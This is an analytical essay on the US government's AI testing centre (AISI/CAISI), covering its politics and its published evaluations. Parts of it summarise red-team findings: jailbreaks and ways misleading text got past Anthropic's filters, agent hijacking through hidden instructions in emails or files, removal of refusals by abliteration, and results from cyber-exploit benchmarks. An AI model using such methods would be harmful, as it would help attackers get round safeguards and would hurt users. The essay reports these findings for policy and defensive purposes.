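Chemists at a national laboratory and analysts at Homeland Security choose the subjects. Much of the basic chemistry is public, so questions about it would show little. The analysts know which steps real groups have failed at, and the chemists know which published methods fail in practice. NIST's staff use this knowledge to write 60 questions with fixed wording, an answer key and a marking scheme. They also write practice questions and keep another set for later. An older model is tested on the same questions for comparison.

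Chemists with security clearances then mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Two people mark each answer, and a third settles disagreements. Judged against the published literature, the new model gets 21 of the 60 questions right (35 percent) and the older one 12 (20 percent). But the cleared chemists know that 17 of the new model's 21 answers rely on published methods that don't work, and they find two other answers that contradict the literature but are correct. The new model's real score is therefore 6 out of 60 (10 percent). An uncleared grader would have accepted the 17 wrong answers and rejected the two correct ones.

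The older model's real score is 1, for a question the new model also got right. The two models differ on five questions, all in the new one's favor. If they were equally good, a result this one-sided would still occur about 6 percent of the time. NIST's staff would call that suggestive but not conclusive and ask for more questions, which the chemists would have to find time to write.

The center now has to report the results to the developer, but classification again limits what it can share. It can't hand over the six answers, because confirming that they are correct would reveal a secret. If the developer employs people with clearances, the testers can brief them in a secure room. Otherwise, the testers can say only that the model gives serious help with a certain stage of production. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests or adds a filter, and the testers retest it with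 the questions they held back. Under Biden's memorandum, the national security adviser would also have received the results before release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.

### The memorandum's replacement

Shaw (2025) warned in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day in office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order that day but left the memorandum in place until 5 June 2026, when he replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The first complaint may refer to NSM-25's passages on civil rights, and neither is an objection to testing models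 for weapons risks.

The new memorandum drops the old division of labor. Trump did not address it to the commerce or health secretaries, who had both received Biden's. He assigned the standardization of test methods to the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the NSA's director, and to the director of national intelligence. Most of the text concerns whether the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers will use is reliable, secure and controllable. Biden had kept the testing of AI for the government's own security work separate from AISI's tests of what the public could do with a model. Three days before he signed the new memorandum, Trump had given the NSA a leading role in classified cyber tests through Executive Order 14409. The new memorandum does not assign the corresponding chemical, biological or nuclear tests to anyone, though a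 classified annex due within 90 days may do so.

The taskforce therefore lost the presidential directive that had given it its mandate. The remaining public guidance is the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement, in which Lutnick told the center to coordinate with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. He did not name TRAINS, and his list leaves out the health department, whose scientists had helped with the biology tests of o1. The list is not exhaustive, so NIH may still take part. But a commerce secretary can change this arrangement with another statement, and cannot order the NSA or a nuclear laboratory to cooperate.

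CISA's place has also become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the agency was not included in a new White House group on AI, which is separate from TRAINS. Experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

### Secrecy or inactivity

Two years after its founding, the taskforce appears to have published nothing under its own name, whether a report, benchmark, risk assessment or record of a meeting. The closest thing to a public example of its work is the o1 evaluation, in which NSA and CISA specialists judged how realistic the hacking challenges were. The report on that evaluation appeared four weeks after the taskforce was founded, and the agencies may have agreed to help before then.

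In May 2026 NIST added a note to the founding announcement saying that the taskforce had kept expanding and had participants from "more than 10 agencies", but the note does not name them. The founding list contains four departments besides Commerce, or eight bodies counting the NSA, CISA, NIH and the Defense Department's AI office. Depending on how NIST counted, the taskforce may have more than doubled or gained only a few members.

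NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also from May 2026, contains the fullest description of current work, a single sentence stating that evaluators from across the government "may participate" in the center's evaluations and "regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. NIST added that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. That removes one obstacle to the kind of chemical evaluation described above, but NIST did not say that anyone had run such a test. It reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but not how many involved other agencies.

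There is good evidence that officials have kept some of the work quiet. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the center was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies after officials told it to stop publishing assessments. The same people said the White House had told the center to take down its May announcement, which contained NIST's sentence about the taskforce.

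That order cannot explain the preceding eighteen months, when the center was free to publish and did so on other subjects. Classification cannot explain all of it either, because a group that handles secrets can still release a membership list or an unclassified benchmark. In June, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to keep letting the center work with other agencies and to let it publish where possible. He argued for allowing the NSA and the center "to work together" but did not mention that a taskforce for this purpose already existed. He probably would have cited the taskforce if it had been producing much that Congress could see.

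TRAINS most likely operates, but mainly as a network through which the center borrows specialists and collects comments. The results would then appear under the center's name or in classified files, and the taskforce would leave few documents of its own. This explanation fits NIST's wording better than complete inactivity does. But the founding announcement promised joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, and no public evidence shows that the members ever carried out either. NIST could settle much of the doubt by naming the members and publishing the number of joint tests. In December 2024 AISI named the agencies that helped with o1, so the government has not always considered such details too sensitive to release.

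## The 2025 change of government and the renamed institute

The change of government in January 2025 was the first real test of the claim that national security sustains AI testing. AISI was vulnerable because no law required it to exist and the government could easily dismiss most of its staff, who were new. Yet by September the same office, renamed CAISI, was helping OpenAI and Anthropic fix weaknesses in their products.

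### From the revocation to the dismissals at NIST

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 as one of 78 items in a list. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI.

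Trump was more careful with Biden's national security memoranda. He told his national security adviser to review them and recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind. NSM-25, which set out AISI's testing duties, outlasted the broader executive order by sixteen months. This is some evidence that the security label protected it. However, the review covered every Biden security memorandum, whatever its subject, and a president may also leave a document in force because nobody has written a replacement.

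AISI's position was less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* called the institute an "offshoot" of the revoked order. But it was an office of NIST, and Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that revoking the order did not abolish it. The more direct risk came on 23 January, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that obstructed American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. He also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

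In February 2025, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that she was leaving. Reuters reported in *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) that the administration had cancelled the staff's trips to an international AI summit in Paris. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

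A week later, on 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that this would gut AISI. Bloomberg Government wrote only that AISI's staff "could also face cuts". The administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, who are typically in their first year or two in a job. Meyer reported that most of AISI's staff were still on probation because the institute was new.

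On 3 March NIST dismissed only 73 probationary employees, about 15 percent of the number in the earlier report. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that manage federal subsidies for semiconductor factories, and none of the 73 were technical staff. Axios did not explain why the cuts were smaller or give a separate figure for AISI. The institute may also have lost people through resignations, but most of its testers probably kept their jobs. The danger of mass dismissals had therefore passed three months before the institute got its new name.

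### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

Lutnick announced the renaming on 3 June. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI systems, with continued work on their safety and vulnerabilities. That is accurate about the tasks, but Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only as part of the old name. Safety had been central to the institute's May 2024 strategy, which NIST announced with two core principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science.

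The table compares AISI's main testing tasks under Biden with those in the Commerce Department's June statement and the White House's July plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The first column draws on the 2024 agreements with developers, NSM-25 and the TRAINS announcement.

| Task | AISI in 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with access before and after release | Voluntary, with no mention of release dates | Evaluations in partnership with developers |
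| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Included, as examples of "demonstrable risks" | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department leads; TRAINS also covers them | Not named | Part of weapons of mass destruction |
| AI acting autonomously | Included | Not named | Research on controlling AI |
| Foreign models | Not among the main tasks | Added | Added, including political censorship in Chinese models |

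Most of what AISI had done in practice survived, including its role as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The hacking and biology tests in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 evaluations would fit the new mission unchanged. Tests of a model's ability to do AI research fit less easily. They might count as measuring "the state of international AI competition", another task on Lutnick's list, but that task concerns who is ahead, whereas AISI had listed AI development alongside weapons and cyber risks.

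Lutnick omitted nuclear weapons and autonomous AI, but NSM-25 covered both, and a commerce secretary cannot repeal a presidential memorandum. For a year after the renaming, the testing center therefore formally had two sets of instructions, and the older set still covered loss of control. In practice its staff would be more likely to follow the secretary who oversaw them, and Lutnick had told them to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Because it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model will escape its operators than to demonstrate that it can find a software flaw, which is relatively easy, a strict reading of that phrase would exclude loss of control until after an incident.

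The Action Plan was more open to risks that testers cannot yet demonstrate. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised its section on government evaluations for recognizing that the most powerful systems may soon pose new security risks. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan called on CAISI to evaluate those risks with the companies building the models, and on NIST and other agencies to prioritize recruiting experts. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation highlighted the plan's call for investment in interpretability (working out why a model produced a given output), control and robustness, and described the lack of interpretability as a national security risk. All three are standard subjects in AI safety research, so the administration was proposing to pay for much of that research five months after Vance dismissed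 "hand-wringing about safety".

The plan consisted of recommendations, though, and Bullock warned that its value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed. An agency could also fund research into control for years without testing whether a particular model can evade it.

The largest additions concerned foreign rivals. Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden malicious behavior in them and track how widely people were adopting foreign AI. In its Action Plan, the administration also wanted CAISI to research whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", according to the law firm Steptoe. Lutnick's statement contains no instruction to publish anything. He also mentioned working with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

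CAISI was also to represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. AISI's international plans in 2024 had focused on cooperation, and NIST had planned to convene the world's AI safety institutes near San Francisco. Guarding companies against foreign rules has little to do with measuring risk, and may make CAISI appear less neutral. If the same office defends American developers abroad and reports that their models are safer than Chinese ones, foreign governments have a reason to doubt those reports even when the measurements are sound.

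Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming was a real change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. He was right about the language and the new international role, but only partly right about the tests themselves. The June statement kept the main weapons-related hazards and the access arrangements, and cooperation with UK AISI continued, although Lutnick had not listed it as a task. CAISI's actions over the following months are better evidence of its priorities than the wording.

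### The weaknesses found in ChatGPT Agent and Claude

On 25 September 2025 CAISI published a three-paragraph account of its work with the two companies that had signed agreements in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that the center and UK AISI identified security issues in the companies' systems, and that the companies made improvements as a result. The account includes no findings and refers readers to posts the companies had published on 12 September, so everything the public learned about these tests came from the developers.

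OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and later tested the released version. In July it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it produced a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. It reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

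Anthropic's tests covered its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both governments tested several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued afterward. They found that misleading text could fool the filters and that disguised harmful requests could get through. They also found universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work for many harmful requests. An automated system had developed one of them from a weaker version.

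Anthropic patched the weaknesses involving misleading text and improved its detection of disguised requests. One of the universal jailbreaks exposed a problem that a patch would not have solved, so the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. It was still using the automated system's jailbreak to improve its defenses when it published the post. Anthropic gave no repair times, so its speed cannot be compared with OpenAI's one business day.

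These accounts were the clearest public evidence up to that point that federal testing had changed a product. But they come from the developers, who chose what to disclose and had reason to present the partnership as a success. If CAISI had found a weakness that a company decided not to fix, the company probably would not have mentioned it in a post like this.

It is also hard to tell how much of the work was American. Anthropic attributed most of its findings to "government red-teamers" from both countries together. OpenAI distinguished between the two institutes and said that UK AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse. That work began in May 2025, involved roughly weekly meetings, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports by the release of GPT-5 in August. CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. The flaws it found could let an attacker take over a user's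 browser session, which is serious for users but far less dangerous than a capability that could cause mass casualties. OpenAI said that CAISI had also been evaluating its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year. Those evaluations are closer to catastrophic risk, but OpenAI did not include the results.

Access seems to have deepened, at least at Anthropic. In 2024 AISI had used a reduced-safeguard Claude to grade answers. By 2025 Anthropic was supplying versions that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then try it against stronger defenses. It also shared internal documents about its safeguards and let testers see the filters' scores during testing. This access suggests that the institute was not losing its standing with developers.

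CAISI and its British partner described the purpose of their collaboration differently. NIST said that Trump had tasked CAISI, through the Action Plan, with protecting the private sector from AI security risks. The UK AI Security Institute said the collaboration was meant to help developers strengthen their systems and give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. The difference could be a matter of presentation, since NIST had good reason to connect its work to the president's plan. But NIST also said that CAISI had helped American developers "for the last year", which credited the Trump administration with several months of work by Biden's AISI.

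### Would the work have survived under another name?

The institute survived for more than four months of Trump's term under its old name, and it still had access to unreleased systems from a leading developer. Government testers examined the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025, twelve days before Lutnick renamed the institute. The draft announcement that kept the word "safety" also suggests that some officials did not think the old name threatened the institute's survival. The renaming may have protected the institute from later attacks, but it cannot explain why the institute escaped the cuts in March.

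The security argument is stronger if it attributes the institute's survival to what it tested, whatever it was called. Some defenders argued on security grounds in February. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the cuts would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, instead defended the institute mainly for coordinating work that the whole industry needed. Two weeks later NIST dismissed far fewer people than expected. The timing fits the security argument, but no public evidence shows that the argument persuaded the officials who made the decision.

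Howard Lutnick is a more likely reason that the March dismissals spared technical staff. At his confirmation hearing, about three weeks before the threat of mass dismissals was reported, he praised NIST's AI scientists and called the agency "an essential hub of knowledge". He said he would try to get the United States to set voluntary AI standards that the rest of the world would follow. He was enthusiastic about scientific expertise and standards, and mentioned cybersecurity as a model of light-touch regulation rather than as a danger. He became commerce secretary just as the threat became public. Nobody has reported that he intervened to shorten the list, so this explanation is also circumstantial. But he had authority over NIST and a stated reason to keep its AI experts, and four months later he gave them their new mission.

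The industry support that MacKenzie credited was certainly necessary in one respect, because the testing would have stopped if OpenAI and Anthropic had withdrawn. Both companies had good reasons to stay. Government experts were finding flaws in their products, and OpenAI said publicly that the partnerships would increase the adoption of AI. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing" under updated agreements (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST said it had renegotiated the agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

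It is unclear whether companies saved the office from the cuts. Elon Musk led the cost-cutting team pushing the dismissals across the government. Meyer noted that Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta in helping AISI to develop its guidelines. The developers that worked most closely with the institute were therefore Musk's competitors, which may have limited their influence over him.

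Green-Lowe also argued, correctly, that eliminating AISI would save a trivial amount. But the institute's low cost gave it little protection in February 2025, because the administration was choosing whom to dismiss by how recently they had been hired. That left a new institute more exposed than an expensive old one. Low cost probably mattered more later, when keeping CAISI required no difficult budget decision. It could also have made the office easier to abolish, since few people outside the field would have noticed.

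Congress had even less to do with it in 2025. Lawmakers had failed to write the institute into law, so Lutnick could have closed it without breaking a statute. A year later, Transformer likewise argued that a law would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish. By January 2026, in a background paper for a hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) was describing CAISI as a "hub for AI technical expertise" and listing Lutnick's tasks. This shows that Congress had accepted the renamed center, but too late to have protected AISI.

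Lutnick named cyber, biological and chemical risks but left out loss of control, privacy and civil rights. The security framing explains most of that selection. Foreign spies and terrorists can misuse a model to break into networks or make weapons, and these dangers are easy to describe as threats to the nation. Discrimination is harder to describe that way, and Trump had already ordered that AI should be free of "engineered social agendas". Loss of control is a borderline case, because it could cause a national catastrophe without an enemy. The rival explanations don't predict which tasks survived. Lutnick's respect for NIST's scientists, the companies' cooperation and the small budget were all reasons to keep the institute, but they were equally good reasons to keep its work on autonomous AI.

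I therefore think the security framing did more to shape the testing center's mission than to save the center. Internal records of how 497 planned dismissals became 73 could change my view, particularly if they showed that someone had exempted AISI's staff because of their work on weapons and cyber risks.

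## Published evaluations of Chinese models

In its Action Plan, the Trump administration asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI published at least six evaluations between September 2025 and September 2026. These six concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

| Published | Model and developer | What CAISI measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Capability, agent hijacking, jailbreaking, political narratives, cost, adoption |
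| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Capability, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, also known as Zhipu) | Capability, agent hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested with UK AISI | Cyber capability |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Cyber capability |

The V4 Pro report was the last before White House officials told the center in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. Reports on Chinese models resumed in July.

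### The first DeepSeek report

For its first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and others were built privately with universities and other federal agencies. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.

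CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read while working for a user. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

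Evaluators also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's summary gives the hijacking and narrative results only as ratios, which are hard to interpret because "12 times more likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent.

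CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had still risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

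The December report on Kimi K2 Thinking was shorter and calmer in tone. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI measured censorship as the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model agreed with. This time it published the rates, which were about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A month after its release, people had downloaded the model only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age.

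### How CAISI calculated "eight months behind"

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
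| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

To turn such scores into a single number, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method for marking exams in which some questions are harder than others. Each model *i* has an unknown capability θᵢ and each task *j* an unknown difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

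*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the full record of successes and failures, which covered 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field. It then put capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

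V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent.

To estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

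The sampling error in this estimate is small. If the American frontier rose from around 800 to 1,260 points in about eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month, so the 28-point error on V4 Pro's score equals about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with models released two months earlier, while on CAISI's tests the lag was six months longer.

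One explanation is that V4 Pro had trained on some public benchmark questions, which would not help it on PortBench, a test that CAISI keeps private. But the gap was just as wide on the hacking challenges, which are public, so difficulty probably explains part of it. On the easiest benchmarks, high scores leave little room for differences to show, as in mathematics, where all three models score above 90 percent. The method also assumes a single underlying capability, so the "eight months" figure averages a small deficit in mathematics with a large one in hacking. CAISI tested V4 Pro on only a subset of the 285 hacking challenges and used the statistical model above to estimate its results on the rest.

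### The cyber results of July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) replaces measures of cost and adoption with tests of how well the model could attack software and what it would refuse to do. It compares GLM-5.2 mainly with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected cyber defenders.

The most demanding test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, Opus 4.8 38 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. On cyber benchmarks alone,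 GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Across all fields, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded those answers for willingness and detail but not for accuracy, so a detailed but useless invented procedure could score as high as a real one.

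GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. For each model and type of attack, staff used practice scenarios to choose the strongest of 31 public attacks, then tried it on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than it needed for other open-weight models, but fewer than for the American closed models.

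A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) added a test closer to a real break-in. In "The Last Ones", a model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 computers and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it access. They noted that the exercise was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that the designers had deliberately built. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the leading American models did so in 20 on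 average.

### Capability, product security and rivalry

The measures in these reports concern three quite different things:

| Measure | Mainly informs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, hacking challenges, network attacks | Catastrophic capability | They measure what an attacker could do with the model |
| Compliance with cyber and biology requests | Partly catastrophic capability | Refusals slow down casual misuse, but users can remove them from an open-weight model |
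| Agent hijacking | Product security | The victim is the person or company using the model |
| Mathematics, science and software scores | Commercial rivalry | They rank developers, and are only indirect signs of danger |
| Cost, adoption, political narratives | Commercial and political rivalry | They concern buyers and influence |

The jailbreaking results for these models are less alarming than they look because, as CAISI notes, anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals by editing the weights, a method known as abliteration. The 94 percent figure for DeepSeek matters to a company putting the model into a customer service product. But a determined attacker would get past the refusals either way, so the capability score is what matters for judging the risk from that attacker.

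By this sorting, about a quarter of the capability testing concerns catastrophic risk. Seven of the 28 capability benchmarks for four models were cyber tests: two of eight for Kimi K2 Thinking, one of nine for V4 Pro, two of nine for GLM-5.2 and both of those for Kimi K3. In the first DeepSeek report, at least two of the 13 performance benchmarks were cyber tests. Excluding that report, the cyber share rose from three of 17 before the June order to four of 11 after it. The September assessment of GLM-5.3 covered only cyber capability.

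The proportion makes the program look better than it was in one respect, because cyber was the only hazard for which CAISI published a capability measurement. GPQA and FrontierScience, another science test, include chemistry and biology, but their exam questions test little of what is needed to make weapons. None of the published findings covers nuclear weapons or a model's tendency to act outside its operator's control, though staff may have tested for these privately.

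Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, objected to the change of emphasis. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had asked for, and called this a "critical gap". The omission leaves the plan's most specific instruction about Chinese models unfulfilled. But it does not weaken the measurement of catastrophic risk, for which the July reports were more useful than the earlier ones.

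### Are the comparisons fair?

Lutnick's summary of the first report, that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind," is fair if the comparison is with the best closed model on cyber and software tasks, but it is wrong as a general description. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight benchmarks that CAISI listed again in December. However, V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six of the eight, including software engineering (55 percent to 43), and lost on the two cyber tests. It also beat Claude Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. A company choosing an open-weight model in September 2025 had good reason to pick DeepSeek for much of its work.

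The cost comparison had a similar weakness because it used a single reference model. In the V4 Pro report, CAISI explained that it had excluded American models that were significantly weaker or significantly more expensive per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper than that model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI thus reversed its finding from seven months earlier and published the reversal under the same administration.

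CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that the developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Its safeguard tests compared Chinese models with no added filters to American products with their public filters on. That is the right comparison for someone who downloads the model, but it understates the protection a customer of Z.ai's own service might have. The capability tests used reduced-safeguard versions of the American models, so the published capability gap is between what laboratories can build. An attacker choosing between a filtered American model and an unfiltered Chinese one faces a smaller gap, or none.

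CAISI made some effort to get good performance from the Chinese models. It used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to rule out errors in its setup. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also fixed its list of benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. However, outsiders can't repeat private tests such as PortBench, so they must trust CAISI on some of the benchmarks that show the largest gaps. Scores on the public benchmarks are also unstable. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint report with UK AISI, a difference larger than the stated error.

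Critics also suspect the conclusions because they suit the government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasted the widening gap CAISI reported with an index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, on which the gap had stayed about the same. CAISI's next report weakened the charge by finding GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier than V4 Pro had been. Politicians can use findings of either weakness or strength in Chinese models. Lutnick cited a large gap as a reason to buy American, and in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet in arguing that Chinese models are dangerous.

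Independent tests are better evidence on this point, and on cyber capability they mostly agree with CAISI. Like CAISI, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but it found the model closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long ones, which put it four to seven months behind. The research group Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit from that conclusion, so the UK AISI and Epoch results deserve more weight.

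Evaluations agree less on overall capability, where results depend on the mix of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a Mozilla estimate of a three-to-six-month gap in September 2026 and reported in November that the gap might have grown to nine months.

### Why foreign models got the public reports

CAISI's published evaluations focus on Chinese models partly for practical reasons. The center can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without asking anyone. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's help, and the developer could stop cooperating if the center published something embarrassing. Publishing details of an unfixed flaw in a widely used product could also help attackers.

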